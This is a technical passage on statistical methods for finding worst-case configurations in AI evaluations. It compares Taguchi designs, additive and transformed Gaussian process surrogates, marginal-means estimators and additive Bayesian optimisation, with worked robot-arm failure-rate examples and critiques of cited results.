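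Mak and Wu also compared the methods on two simulated engineering problems. They used a variant from the 1990 paper that tests in rounds, dropping the worst-looking level of each factor after each round and running a smaller array on the rest. One version judged levels by their averages and the other by their single best run. On a piston problem with seven factors and 136 runs, the version based on averages gave the worst result of the four methods compared. On an electrical circuit problem with eight factors and 204 runs, it gave the best result, while the version based on single runs did poorly. An engineer could not have predicted this from knowing the two systems. Mak and Wu propose a compromise that averages only the better runs at each level.

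Scores are much noisier in web design, where each visitor either buys something or doesn't. *A Comparison of the Taguchi Method and Evolutionary Optimization in Multivariate Testing* (Jiang, Legrand et al., 2018) simulated visitors to web pages that differed in features such as headline and button colour. It compared Taguchi's method with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly recombines the most successful pages, and gave both the same number of visitors. With four features of three levels each, Taguchi's method tested nine of the 81 possible pages. When the effects added up, the page it predicted to be best was clearly better than the best of the nine. Taguchi's method matched the evolutionary algorithm once there were about 500,000 visitors, but did worse with fewer.

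Jiang and colleagues then used eight features with 15,552 combinations, and Taguchi's method tested 36 of them. The predicted page again beat the best tested one by a wide margin, though it needed more than five million visitors to match the evolutionary algorithm. After they added interactions between pairs of features, the predicted page was no longer significantly better than the best tested page. One of the researchers worked for Evolv, which sells the evolutionary algorithm, and this is a reason for caution when comparing that algorithm with Taguchi's method. It matters less when comparing the predicted page with the best tested one, since both came from the same Taguchi experiment.

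A model can identify the right configuration and still predict its score inaccurately. *Enhancing Experimental Efficiency in Materials Design* (2025) describes a welding experiment in which a Taguchi model fitted to 25 runs had a root-mean-square error of 1.33. A Gaussian process, a surrogate that gives each untested configuration both a predicted score and an uncertainty, had an error of 1.00 using only 20 runs chosen one after another. The Taguchi model's predictions were also systematically too low, which in a safety evaluation would make the system look better than it is. Level averages also give no prediction for settings between the tested levels of a continuous factor, such as welding current or camera angle.

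## Additive surrogates for many continuous inputs

Camera angle, light intensity and table height can take any value within a range, so a few levels cover them only coarsely. For continuous inputs like these, an additive surrogate uses one smooth curve per input instead of a table of level averages. Statisticians often fit these curves with a Gaussian process, which can work from few runs and predicts scores between the tested settings.

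### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process predicts the score of an untested configuration from the scores of similar ones. The analyst chooses a kernel, a function k(x, x′) that gives the assumed similarity between the scores at x and x′. A common choice for one input that runs from 0 to 1 is the squared-exponential kernel,

k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / θ²),

which equals 1 for identical settings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The length-scale θ controls how fast it falls. The prediction is a constant μ plus a weighted sum of the similarities between x and the n runs:

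f̂(x) = μ + q₁k(x, x⁽¹⁾) + q₂k(x, x⁽²⁾) + … + qₙk(x, x⁽ⁿ⁾).

If the scores have no noise, the weights q are the ones that make the formula reproduce every observed score. The model also gives a variance for each prediction, which is zero at the inputs already run and grows with distance from them.

Suppose μ is a failure rate of 30% and the only run so far gave 50%. If a configuration has a similarity of 0.7 to that run, its predicted failure rate is 30 + 0.7 × 20 = 44%, and the run has removed 0.7², or 49%, of its initial variance. If the similarity is near zero, the prediction stays near 30% and the variance barely changes.

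The ordinary kernel multiplies the similarities for all the inputs. If θ is 0.5 and two configurations differ by 0.3 on every input, the similarity for each input is 0.70. The product is 0.49 for two inputs, 0.03 for ten and 0.0007 for twenty. This rapid fall in similarity limits how far a model can generalise from its runs, as *Combining additivity and active subspaces for high-dimensional Gaussian process modeling* (2024) points out.

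Durrande, Ginsbourger and Roustant (2011), in *Additive Covariance Kernels for High-Dimensional Gaussian Process Modeling*, measured the effect on random functions, using ten runs per input. When θ was less than half the range of each input, the share of variance the model explained fell sharply as the number of inputs grew. When they increased θ in proportion to √d, ten runs per input gave very good predictions with up to 100 inputs. An ordinary Gaussian process can therefore predict f well with many inputs if f changes slowly along each one.

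### Additive kernels

An additive kernel sums the similarities instead of multiplying them:

k(x, x′) = w₁k₁(x₁, x₁′) + w₂k₂(x₂, x₂′) + … + w_d k_d(x_d, x_d′),

where the weights w add up to 1. Two configurations that differ by 0.3 on every input now have a similarity of 0.70 however many inputs there are. The prediction also splits into one curve per input,

f̂(x) = μ + m₁(x₁) + m₂(x₂) + … + m_d(x_d),

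so the analyst can find its highest point by taking the highest point of each curve. With ten inputs and 101 settings per input, this means checking 1,010 values instead of about 10²⁰ combinations.

Durrande and colleagues also tried functions in which half the variance came from a non-additive part, again with ten runs per input. As the number of inputs grew, the model with the ordinary kernel soon explained almost none of the variance, while the model with the additive kernel still recovered the additive trend.

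An additive kernel can also predict a high score far from any run. Duvenaud, Nickisch and Rasmussen (2011), in *Additive Gaussian Processes*, sampled a sum of two sine waves only in a small L-shaped region, some distance from a peak. Their model recovered both waves and predicted the peak. They argue that a model that relies only on local similarity would need examples of every relevant combination of inputs.

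The model's uncertainty estimate can be badly wrong, though. Durrande and colleagues show that runs at three corners of a rectangle determine the prediction at the fourth with zero variance. For the robot arm in the two-by-two example, an additive Gaussian process fitted to the three milder results would again predict 35% for the fourth, with zero variance, when the true rate is 75%.

Real data often departs from additivity too. Duvenaud and colleagues compared models on five regression datasets. A Gaussian process with only main effects had a slightly lower error than the ordinary one for concrete strength (0.149 against 0.157), but a higher error on the other four, including house prices (0.161 against 0.092). They also fitted a kernel with interactions of every order and estimated how much weight each order should have. It matched or beat the best alternative on all five datasets.

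### Link functions

Some functions that are not additive become additive on another scale. A generalised additive model has the form

f(x) = φ(h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + … + h_d(x_d)),

where φ is the link function. If φ is strictly increasing, a higher sum always means a higher f. The configuration that maximises the sum therefore also maximises f, and an evaluator can find it by maximising each h separately.

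The robot arm's failure rates fit this form exactly. Shifting the camera triples the failure rate in both bright light (5% to 15%) and dim light (25% to 75%), and dimming the light multiplies it by five at either camera position. Effects that multiply on the original scale add up after taking logarithms:

ln 75 = ln 15 + ln 25 − ln 5.

The interaction, which made up 14% of the variance on the original scale, disappears on the logarithmic scale. The evaluator could then correctly predict the fourth configuration's result from the three milder ones, but only if they knew that the logarithm was the right scale.

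| Scale on which the effects add up | Predicted failure rate with both changes |
|---|---|
| Failure rate itself | 35% |
| Square root | 44% |
| Logarithm | 75% |

Three results are not enough to tell which scale is right, because an additive model fits them perfectly on any of these scales. The predicted worst case is the same on all of them: dim light with a shifted camera. The choice of scale affects how bad the predicted worst case is much more than which configuration it is.

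If a function has exactly this form, the worst setting of one input is the same whatever values the other inputs take. Averaging the untransformed f over all configurations would then also identify the worst settings. The link helps when there are few runs, because the effects of the other inputs cancel out of a small balanced average only on the additive scale. No increasing link can remove an interaction that changes which setting is worst.

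Lin and Joseph (2020), in *Transformation and Additivity in Gaussian Process*, estimate the link from the runs. They use the Box–Cox family of transformations,

φ⁻¹(y) = (y^λ − 1) / λ, or ln y when λ = 0,

and choose the λ that makes the scores as close to additive as possible. λ = 1 leaves the scale unchanged apart from a constant, and λ = 0.5 corresponds to a square root. Their model combines an additive kernel, with weight 1 − η, and an ordinary kernel, with weight η, so an η near zero means that the effects nearly add up after the transformation. An R package, *TAG* (Lin, 2026), fits the model.

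Lin and Joseph tested it on five standard functions with ten runs per input:

| Function | Inputs | Estimated λ | Estimated η | Error, ordinary Gaussian process | Error, transformed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franke | 2 | −0.5 | 0.238 | 0.035 | 0.031 |
| OTL circuit | 6 | 0.5 | 0.029 | 0.046 | 0.026 |
| Piston | 7 | 0 | 0.000 | 0.012 | 0.00005 |
| Robot arm | 8 | 1 | 0.010 | 0.035 | 0.030 |
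| Wing weight | 10 | 0 | 0.0001 | 2.892 | 0.217 |

The largest gains came on the piston and wing weight functions, where a logarithm removed nearly all the interactions. This is expected for wing weight, which is a product of powers of the inputs plus one small extra term. On the robot arm formula, using no transformation worked best, and the gain was modest.

Box–Cox transformations need positive scores, but many configurations in AI evaluations never fail and so score zero. Kim and colleagues suggest adding a constant to f, which leaves the location of the optimum unchanged, although it can change how additive the transformed function is. Adding 5 percentage points to the robot arm's failure rates before taking logarithms would change the prediction for the fourth configuration from 75% to 55%.

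### The marginal-means estimator

Kim and colleagues extend the analysis of marginal means to continuous inputs in a method they call Black-box Optimization via Marginal Means (BOMM). They define the transformed marginal mean of input l as

mₗ(xₗ) = ∫ φ⁻¹(f(x)) dx₋ₗ,

where the integral runs over all the inputs except l. To compute it, one puts the scores on the additive scale, holds input l at xₗ and averages over everything else. The chosen configuration takes, for each input separately, the setting with the lowest estimated marginal mean. An evaluator looking for the worst case would take the highest.

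Nobody can compute these averages directly, because f is known only at the n runs. Kim and colleagues therefore fit Lin and Joseph's model and average its predictions. In their notation the model is

f(x) = φ(A(x) + Z(x)),

where A is a Gaussian process with an additive kernel and Z is one with an ordinary kernel. The additive part A often cannot reproduce all the observed scores, since f need not be additive on any scale. Z accounts for what is left over, and η is its share of the model's variance.

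The method then works as follows:

1. Choose n configurations with a Latin hypercube design, which divides the range of each input into n equal slices and puts one run in each slice.
2. Run them all, and estimate the link, the curves and η from the scores.
3. Average the fitted A + Z over all the other inputs to get a curve for each input.
4. Search each curve on a grid of settings, and combine the best ones.

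With squared-exponential kernels, step 3 has an exact formula and needs no simulation. The design also doesn't need the strict balance of an orthogonal array, since the fitted model separates the effects of the inputs. The result is usually a configuration nobody has run.

### How fast the optimality gap shrinks

The optimality gap is the difference between the true score at the chosen configuration and the score at the true optimum. Kim and colleagues prove that the gap for their estimator is of order

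n^(−k/(4k+2))

if f is exactly additive after a strictly increasing link. The link and the curves must have k continuous derivatives, with k at least 2, and the runs must be uniformly random. For an ordinary Gaussian process, they cite a bound of order n^(−ν/d), where ν sets the smoothness of the kernel (from a family called Matérn kernels) and the runs are in the best possible places. The number of inputs d appears in the second exponent but not in the first.

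With k = 2, the first exponent is 1/5. With ν = 5/2, a common choice, the second is 5/(2d).

| Bound | Exponent | Increase in runs needed to halve the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Additive after a link, any number of inputs | 1/5 | 32 times |
| Ordinary, 6 inputs | 5/12 | 5 times |
| Ordinary, 10 inputs | 1/4 | 16 times |
| Ordinary, 20 inputs | 1/8 | 256 times |

The exponents are equal at 12.5 inputs, so with these values the additive bound shrinks faster only with 13 or more inputs. More smoothness wouldn't help much, because k/(4k+2) is always below 1/4. The constants in the additive bound may also depend on d, so more inputs can still make the gap larger for a given number of runs.

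The ordinary bound applies to functions in the Matérn class, which have smoothness of order ν + d/2, according to *Introduction To Gaussian Process Regression In Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2023). With ν = 5/2, this is 7.5 for ten inputs and 12.5 for twenty, whereas the additive bound requires only two derivatives. But the ordinary bound allows any interaction between inputs that is smooth enough. Bull (2011) proves in *Convergence rates of efficient global optimization algorithms* that no search strategy can guarantee a better exponent than ν/d over the whole Matérn class.

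The additive bound, by contrast, is probably loose. Its proof starts from Horowitz and Mammen (2007), in *Rate-optimal estimation for a general class of nonparametric regression models*, who showed how to estimate such a model with an average error of order n^(−k/(2k+1)). A small average error can hide a large error at the one configuration that matters, so Kim and colleagues convert it into a bound on the largest error anywhere, which halves the exponent. The gap is at most twice that largest error: the prediction may be too low at the chosen configuration and too high at the true minimum. (The inequality they use for the conversion holds for functions of one input but not, in general, for functions of several. Applying it to each curve separately appears to give the same exponent under slightly stronger conditions.)

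Horowitz and Mammen's rate also allows for noise in the scores, while Kim and colleagues assume there is none. Without noise, a much simpler plan with no surrogate would do better under the same additivity assumption. An engineer could vary one input at a time over evenly spaced settings, hold the others fixed, and keep the best setting of each. This works because the link is increasing, so the best setting of one input doesn't depend on the others. With n/d runs per input and two derivatives, the gap would shrink like n⁻². The practical reason to use the surrogate is that it averages over the other inputs, so it can tolerate some noise and some interaction. For the Gaussian-process version, Kim and colleagues prove that the gap goes to zero even with mild interactions, provided that the marginal means still identify the true optimum, but they don't prove a rate.

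Some evaluators also know the direction of an effect, for instance that dimmer light never helps the robot. In *Isotonic surrogate modeling for computer experiments with many input variables*, Kim and Mak (2026) build this knowledge into an additive surrogate with a link. They prove that its prediction error shrinks at about n^(−1/3) regardless of the number of inputs. An earlier method for functions with known directions has a rate of n^(−1/(2+d)) for d inputs, or n^(−1/13) for 11. On a simulator of an aircraft wing spar with 11 inputs and 110 runs, their model predicted better than an ordinary Gaussian process, while two existing methods that used the known directions did worse. If the direction of every effect is known, the worst case is at the bad end of every input's range, and the surrogate is needed only to predict the score there.

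### Tests on known functions and a neutrino shield

Kim and colleagues tested BOMM+, a version of their method that changes its averaging rule when the fitted model indicates strong interactions. They used four functions with known minima: the six-hump camel and OTL circuit functions (six inputs each), the piston function (seven) and the wing weight function (ten). They used ten runs per input and repeated each test 20 times with new designs.

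BOMM+ had the smallest gaps on all four functions. The ordinary surrogates were a standard Gaussian process and a deep Gaussian process, which feeds the output of one Gaussian process into another. Both beat pick-the-winner on wing weight but did worse on the camel function, where 60 runs were probably too few to fit the surface well.

All four functions have fewer than 13 inputs, so the comparison of exponents can't explain these results. More likely, the method did well because most of the functions suit it. The circuit, piston and wing weight functions are three of the five that Lin and Joseph had already used, and all three were nearly additive after a transformation. The minimum of the wing weight function also lies at one end of the range for nine of its ten inputs, so for those nine a surrogate only has to get the direction of each effect right.

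The camel function does have interactions, but they have little effect on its minimum. It consists of three separate two-input functions, and the only interaction in each is the product of its two inputs. Choosing every input by its exact marginal mean gives a value of 2.00, while the true minimum is 1.91 and the function ranges up to 22.2. For the maximum, several settings of each input tie for the highest exact marginal mean, and combinations of the tied settings give values anywhere from 10.2 to the true maximum. As with DetPep10, the method can do well at one extreme of a function and badly at the other.

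Kim and colleagues also built a nine-input function with interactions of adjustable strength. BOMM+ beat every other method when the interactions were weak. When they were moderate or strong, it matched or beat the best alternative, and the deep Gaussian process came close.

The practical application was a shield for LEGEND, a planned experiment that will look for a rare form of nuclear decay in 1,000 kg of germanium. Stray neutrons can turn some of the germanium into an unwanted isotope whose decays mimic the signal. The shield consists of eight polyethylene panels in a ring around the detectors. The four design inputs are the radius of the ring (180–230 cm) and the thickness (10–15 cm), length (100–150 cm) and tilt (0–20 degrees) of the panels. The aim was to minimise the isotope's production rate.

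Kim and colleagues compared the methods on a simpler simulator, which takes one processor-hour per design, because the full simulation was too slow. Each method got the same 50 runs, and they repeated the test ten times. BOMM+ generally found designs with lower production rates than the other methods. The ordinary surrogates did not reliably improve on pick-the-winner, which takes the best design tested, even with only four inputs and 50 runs. Some did slightly better and some slightly worse.

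### Marginal means and direct optimisation

The tests also compared BOMM+ with two methods that fit Lin and Joseph's model and then search its predictions directly for the lowest value. One uses the full model and the other only the additive part. Both improved on the ordinary surrogates in some tests, but BOMM+ had considerably smaller gaps than either. Kim and colleagues conclude that choosing each input by its marginal mean makes fuller use of the additive structure.

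This can't be the whole explanation. If the fitted model is exactly additive on the transformed scale, averaging over the other inputs leaves the curve for input l plus a constant. Each marginal mean is then lowest where its curve is lowest, and combining these input values minimizes the whole fitted function, so the marginal-means estimate and the direct optimum are the same configuration. Converting back to the original scale doesn't change this, because Lin and Joseph predict the median score, which is φ applied to the fitted sum. On the circuit, piston and wing weight functions, η was close to zero, so the two answers should have been nearly identical.

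Several other differences could have produced the gain:

- A search over ten inputs at once can stop at a point that is not the true minimum of the fitted function, while a grid search of one curve at a time is very unlikely to miss by much. A grid that includes the ends of each range also finds a minimum at an end exactly.
- In the full model, even a small Z can create local dips that attract a direct search. Averaging over the other inputs smooths them out. This doesn't apply to the purely additive competitor.
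- The purely additive model treats departures from additivity as noise, while the full model assigns them to Z. The same runs can therefore produce slightly different curves.
- The published charts show the logarithm of the gap, on which the difference between 0.001 and 0.000001 looks as large as the difference between 1 and 0.001.

On the camel function, where η was larger, the two approaches lead to different choices, and the changed averaging rule in BOMM+ may explain its advantage. For the other three functions, searching the purely additive model one curve at a time would show whether BOMM+ still performs better.

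When each factor in an AI evaluation has a fixed list of levels, the evaluator can find the exact maximum of an additive fit by comparing the levels of each factor in turn. If the gain came from a better numerical search, it would disappear in that setting, and an additive surrogate with a suitable link would do just as well without the averaging step.

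## Choosing the next test with an additive surrogate

In sequential testing, the evaluator can use the surrogate to choose each new run. The standard method is Bayesian optimisation, a search that refits a surrogate as results come in. When there are many factors, this search takes far less computation with an additive surrogate. Researchers disagree about whether an additive surrogate also gives better results than an ordinary Gaussian process.

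### The search loop

After a few initial runs, Bayesian optimisation repeats four steps until the budget runs out:

1. Fit a Gaussian process to all the scores so far.
2. Rate the candidate configurations by their predicted scores and uncertainties.
3. Run the candidate with the highest rating.
4. Add the result to the data and start again.

The formula for the rating is called the acquisition function. A common choice is the upper confidence bound,

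φ(x) = μ(x) + √β · σ(x),

where μ(x) is the predicted score, σ(x) is its standard deviation, and β sets how much uncertainty counts. Suppose one configuration has a predicted failure rate of 60% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and another has 45% with 15 points. With √β = 1 the ratings are 65 and 60, so the evaluator runs the configuration with the higher prediction. With √β = 2 they are 70 and 75, and the more uncertain configuration goes first.

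Another common acquisition function is expected improvement, the average amount by which a configuration would exceed the highest score so far, counting any shortfall as zero.

### One small search per group

A computer can quickly rate all 3,125 combinations of five factors with five levels each, but not the 95 trillion combinations of 20 such factors. For continuous inputs, finding the highest rating to within ζ takes on the order of ζ^(−D) ratings, where D is the number of inputs.

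Kandasamy, Schneider and Póczos (2015), in *High Dimensional Bayesian Optimisation and Bandits via Additive Models*, avoid this with a method called Add-GP-UCB. They assume that f is a sum of M functions, each of which depends on its own group of at most d inputs. No input belongs to two groups. If every group has one input, this is the purely additive model. The Gaussian process gives each group j its own prediction μⱼ and standard deviation σⱼ, and the acquisition function is

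φ̃(x) = Σⱼ [μⱼ(x⁽ʲ⁾) + √β · σⱼ(x⁽ʲ⁾)],

where x⁽ʲ⁾ contains only the inputs in group j. The computer can therefore maximise each bracket separately and join the results into one configuration. For 20 five-level factors in ten pairs, it has to rate 10 × 25 = 250 pairs of levels. For continuous inputs the number of ratings is of order M^(d+1) ζ^(−d). With 20 inputs in ten pairs and ζ = 0.1, this is about 100,000 instead of 10²⁰.

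Add-GP-UCB can change every group at every run. A simpler plan would be to find the worst setting of one group while holding the others fixed, then move to the next group. Kandasamy and colleagues reject this plan because the evaluator has to divide the budget in advance and can't return to an earlier group. It also tests only a few slices of the space, so it relies heavily on additivity.

### The regret bound and its error

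The regret of a run is its optimality gap. The cumulative regret R_T is the sum of the regrets of T runs. The best run has a regret of at most R_T/T, because the smallest of T numbers can't exceed their average. So if R_T grows more slowly than T, the best run gets arbitrarily close to the maximum as T increases.

For squared-exponential kernels, Kandasamy and colleagues give these orders of growth:

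| Method | Bound on cumulative regret |
|---|---|
| Upper confidence bound, ordinary kernel | √(D^(D+2) · T · (log T)^(D+2)) |
| Add-GP-UCB, additive kernel | D · √(d^d · T · (log T)^(d+2)) |

The number of inputs D appears in the exponent of the ordinary bound, but the additive bound has the group size d in the exponent and D only as a multiplying factor.

However, the proof of the additive bound is wrong, as Kandasamy and colleagues acknowledged in a note after publication. In *High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization via Additive Models with Overlapping Groups* (2018), Rolland, Scarlett and colleagues trace the error to the sum of the group standard deviations. This sum is never smaller than the true standard deviation of the total, but it can be larger by any factor because errors in different groups can cancel.

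In the two-by-two robot example, suppose the model starts with independent effects for each light level and camera position, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the evaluator has run three of the four configurations without noise. Under additivity, those three scores determine the fourth, so its true standard deviation is zero. The separate effects remain uncertain, because adding a constant to both light effects and subtracting it from both camera effects changes no total. Each effect still has a standard deviation of 0.5, so adding the light and camera standard deviations gives 1 for the fourth configuration. The sum is also 1 for the three configurations already run, so the uncertainty term gives the fourth no advantage over them.

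The upper confidence bound with the true standard deviation still has a valid guarantee, which for a finite list of configurations is a bound of order √(Tβγ), where γ measures how much T runs can reveal about f. With an additive kernel, β and γ each grow roughly in proportion to D, so the bound is again linear in D. This rule doesn't split into groups, but an evaluator with 3,125 configurations doesn't need it to. For larger problems, *Efficient High Dimensional Bayesian Optimization with Additivity and Quadrature Fourier Features* (Mutny and Krause, 2018) gives the first method for separate groups that has both a valid guarantee and a manageable amount of computation.

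Add-GP-UCB also did well when Kandasamy and colleagues used it to tune the 22 thresholds of a face detector, measuring the detector's accuracy on 1,000 images. Every version with several thresholds per group beat the ordinary Gaussian process, and the best used four groups of up to six. The purely additive version, with one threshold per group, did not beat the ordinary Gaussian process.

Small groups of inputs can help even when they don match the function's true groups. On an artificial function with two groups of 18 inputs, a model given the true groups did worse than models with much smaller groups, probably because a function of 18 inputs is hard to learn from few runs. The additive model's advantage over the ordinary Gaussian process may be partly computational. In the face-detector test, the ordinary method could rate only 1,000 candidates per step, which is very few for a search over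 22 inputs.

### Finding the groups

An evaluator rarely knows which factors interact. Ten factors can be divided into pairs in 945 ways, and 20 factors in about 655 million ways. Kandasamy and colleagues tried a few random groupings every 25 runs and kept the one that made the observed scores most probable.

Later methods search the groupings more systematically. *Discovering and Exploiting Additive Structure for Bayesian Optimization* (Gardner, Guo and colleagues, 2017) used Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that spends more time on groupings that fit the data well. In the same year, Zi Wang and colleagues used Gibbs sampling, which redraws one part of the grouping at a time.

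If lighting interacts with the camera and the camera interacts with table height, separate groups can represent the function only when all three factors share one group. Rolland and colleagues therefore let groups overlap. They draw a graph that links any two inputs sharing a group, and learn the links by Gibbs sampling. The computer uses this graph to find the highest rating. In this example, it finds the worst lighting and the worst table height for each camera position, then compares the camera positions. A chain of 20 five-level factors requires 19 × 25 = 475 ratings of pairs.

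Learning the links takes many runs. On artificial functions, Rolland and colleagues found that models with and without overlap did not differ significantly early in the search, while a model given the true links did much better than both. The overlapping model outperformed the one without overlap only after it had learned most of the links.

Learned links can also mislead the search. Ziomek and Bou-Ammar (2023), in *Are Random Decompositions all we need in High Dimensional Bayesian Optimisation?*, built a function with a peak at (300, 300) and a higher one at (800, 800) that depends on both inputs jointly. They took the initial runs from the region below 600, where the function looks additive. The method of Han, Arora and Scarlett (2020), in *High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization via Tree-Structured Additive Models*, learns a graph without loops. It concluded that the inputs did not interact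 and stayed at the lower peak. (The constants published for this function would actually make the peak at (300, 300) the higher one, so at least one is probably a misprint.)

RDUCB, Ziomek and Bou-Ammar's own method, chooses pairs of inputs at random, without using the data. Before each run, it draws about one pair for every five inputs and fits a model that lets the inputs in each pair interact. Ziomek and Bou-Ammar prove that drawing all pairs with equal probability is the safest rule that doesn't use the data. With any other such rule, an adversary could put the interaction on the pair that the rule is least likely to draw.

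In their tests, RDUCB beat the learned graphs on problems with 74 to 250 inputs, but tied or did slightly worse on some smaller ones. Adding random pairs to HEBO, which had won a 2020 optimisation competition, raised its average score on four tuning tasks from 86.93 to 88.44. The gains were 1.0 to 1.4 points on three tasks and 2.7 on the fourth, where the new score had a standard error of 2.0.

It is unclear how much of this comes from finding real interactions. The 250-input test function is a sum of one-input terms, so it has no interactions to find, and the benefit there may come from not keeping false links. Drawing pairs at random also takes many runs to cover them all. With 20 factors, RDUCB draws four of the 190 pairs for each run, so a particular pair has a 23% chance of never appearing in 70 runs. In the two-peak example, by contrast, it had only three pairs to choose from.

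### Ordinary Gaussian processes with longer length-scales

One argument for additive methods is that ordinary Gaussian processes perform poorly with many inputs. Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi (2024), in *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions*, argue that the usual length-scales cause this. The typical distance between two random configurations grows in proportion to √D, where D is the number of inputs, but the usual length-scales stay the same. With 24 inputs and a length-scale of half the range, even 5,000 runs were nearly unrelated to one another.

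Expected improvement can keep a search close to the best run so far. If the earlier runs are unrelated and the highest score is two standard deviations above the model's average, the next run provably has a similarity of at least 0.75 to the best one. For 20 inputs, a squared-exponential kernel and θ = 0.5, this allows each input to move by only about 6% of its range if all move equally. The search can therefore use all its runs near the first bad configuration it finds.

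Their remedy is to make the length-scales that the model expects in advance grow in proportion to √D. Durrande and colleagues had found that a similar scaling gave accurate predictions with up to 100 inputs. Hvarfner and colleagues tested the scaled model on five tasks with 124 to 6,392 inputs, against specialised methods including RDUCB. The scaled model came first on three tasks and second on the other two. One of the three was a 180-input problem on DNA data, on which RDUCB had earlier beaten the learned graphs.

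These results undermine the argument that many inputs make an additive model necessary. Additive models may still help when the function is additive, and Hvarfner and colleagues expect them to do better when the user knows that it is. Kim and colleagues found smaller gaps with additive models on nearly additive functions, but they fitted the length-scales of their ordinary Gaussian process by maximum likelihood, without the scaled prior. Repeating their tests with that prior would show how much of the advantage remains.

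The benefit of a surrogate also depends on the evaluation budget. In *Match the Geometry Before the Surrogate*, Průšek, Novozámský and Šroubek (2026) searched for molecules described by 256 numbers, with only 30 evaluations per search. They compared a Gaussian process with the scaled prior to a surrogate-free random search that took ever smaller steps from its best result. The Gaussian process led earlier in the search, but after 30 evaluations they detected no difference across 11 tasks.

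Průšek and colleagues also compared drawing candidates from a box with drawing them from a sphere on which real molecules cluster. The sphere gave better results on nine of the 11 tasks when the search picked the best of 2,048 random candidates, but this advantage disappeared when a numerical optimiser maximised the acquisition function. Differences in how methods search for candidates can therefore be mistaken for differences between surrogates, as may have happened in the comparison of marginal means with direct optimisation. An evaluator with five factors and 30 runs has far more data per input, so the surrogate has a better chance of helping.

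Other recent work keeps additive models but tries to limit the harm from wrong links. Liang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical optimization via Bayesian anchored latent trust-regions for structural design*, choose beam sections from a catalogue. Like many AI evaluations, this problem has fixed lists of levels. They use random pairs because they consider links learned from a few noisy simulations too fragile. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization with Learned Variable Interactions*, train a classifier on the existing runs to predict which of two configurations scores higher. They use it to look for inputs whose effect changes direction depending on another input, and switch to a non-additive method if the inputs do not separate into groups. This check needs no extra runs, but its accuracy depends on a classifier trained on a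 small dataset.

### Marginal means in batches

An evaluator who can run several tests at once can refit the surrogate after each batch. Kim and colleagues tried this with their marginal-means method on the seven-input piston function. They started with 35 runs spread across the input space and added seven batches of five, for 70 in total. In each batch, one run tested the configuration that the marginal means predicted to be best. The other four came from a random Latin hypercube design that did not depend on earlier results.

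Over 20 repetitions, as the batches accumulated, this plan reached smaller optimality gaps than either spreading all the runs evenly or choosing batches by expected improvement with an ordinary Gaussian process. The test favoured the marginal-means method because the piston function is almost exactly additive on a logarithmic scale. Kim and colleagues also did not compare the batches with their one-shot version, which had used the same 70 runs in the earlier tests, so the result doesn't show how much the method gained from working in batches.

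### Errors that the search corrects and errors it misses

Running the predicted worst case exposes an additive prediction that is too high. A prediction that is too low can survive, because the search has no reason to test it. Suppose an evaluator has tested two robots under normal conditions, in dim light and with a shifted camera, but not with both changes together:

| | Normal | Dim light | Shifted camera | Both, predicted | Both, true |
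|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 10% | 40% | 40% | 70% | 30% |
| Robot B | 20% | 15% | 15% | 10% | 90% |

For robot A, the search runs the combination next, finds a failure rate of 30%, and corrects the model. The evaluator then correctly reports 40% as the worst case. For robot B, the additive model predicts 10% with no uncertainty, so the search never tries the combination. The evaluator reports 20%, and more runs at the other three configurations would not reveal the mistake.

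The 25-run orthogonal array for five five-level factors protects against this failure, because one of its runs would combine dim light with a shifted camera. With 30 random initial runs, a given pair of levels from two factors has a 29% chance of never being tested together. Neither plan covers every combination of three levels.

The evaluator can also choose some later configurations without the surrogate, as Kim and colleagues did for four runs in every five. If the evaluator picks 20 of 100 configurations at random and uses the surrogate to choose the other 80, the coverage formula gives a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 is among the worst 5% of all possible configurations, however wrong the additive model is.

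Adaptive runs also cluster around settings with high predicted scores, so the evaluator has to fit the model to all the runs together instead of using plain level averages. However, by the end of the search, the evaluator has often already run the predicted worst case, so its score is a measurement. If the search keeps leading to configurations close to that one, the model may have found the true worst case, or it may be missing a worse one, as with robot B. The evaluator can distinguish these possibilities only by running configurations where the model predicts low scores.

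## When interactions move the worst case

The additive surrogate failed on robots A and B because the effect of dim light changed direction with camera position. Dim light made robot A worse at the usual position but better at the shifted one, and did the opposite to robot B. In the two-by-two example, the effects don't add up exactly either, but dim light makes the robot worse at both camera positions, and the surrogate finds the correct worst case. The surrogate can therefore tolerate effects that don't add up exactly, as long as the worst level of each factor stays the worst whatever the other factors are.

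### Two conditions weaker than additivity

Mak and Wu call this the marginal-conditional requirement. Let x̂ᵢ be the level of factor i with the highest marginal mean. If an evaluator holds the other factors at any settings and varies only factor i, x̂ᵢ must give the highest score or tie for it. The proof that marginal means then find the worst case takes one line. Start from any configuration and switch the factors to their x̂ levels one at a time:

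f(x₁, x₂, …, x_d) ≤ f(x̂₁, x₂, …, x_d) ≤ f(x̂₁, x̂₂, …, x_d) ≤ … ≤ f(x̂₁, x̂₂, …, x̂_d).

No switch lowers the score, so no configuration can score higher than the last one.

Additive functions and increasing transformations of them meet the requirement. So do functions satisfying an older condition that Wu and two colleagues proposed in 1987, under which f depends only on the marginal means and never falls when one of them rises. But an evaluator can't verify the requirement from a few runs. With five five-level factors, it has to hold for all 3,125 ways to fix four factors and vary the other.

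Kim and colleagues use a weaker condition, which they call "first-order dominating". The configuration with the highest score must also have the highest sum of marginal means on the scale set by the link function. This means only that perfectly known marginal means would identify the highest-scoring configuration. It doesn't explain when they would, but it separates errors that more runs can correct from those they can't.

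The maximum of the Friedman function meets the weaker condition but not the stronger one. On the five-level grid, the worst level of x₂ depends on x₁. It is 0.9 when x₁ is 0.1, but 0.5 when x₁ is 0.9. The marginal means of both inputs are still highest at 0.7, which is where the true maximum is.

### Changes in size and changes in order

Suppose the robot arm with three yes/no factors has an extra interaction between lighting and camera position:

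f = 10 + 20x₁ + 30x₂ + 5x₃ − 30x₁x₂.

Dim light now adds 20 points to the failure rate at the usual camera position but subtracts 10 at the shifted one, as might happen if the shifted camera faced a lamp. The evaluator runs the same four configurations (000, 011, 101 and 110) and gets failure rates of 10, 45, 35 and 30.

| Factor | Average at level 0 | Average at level 1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
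| Light (x₁) | 27.5 | 32.5 | 5 |
| Camera (x₂) | 22.5 | 37.5 | 15 |
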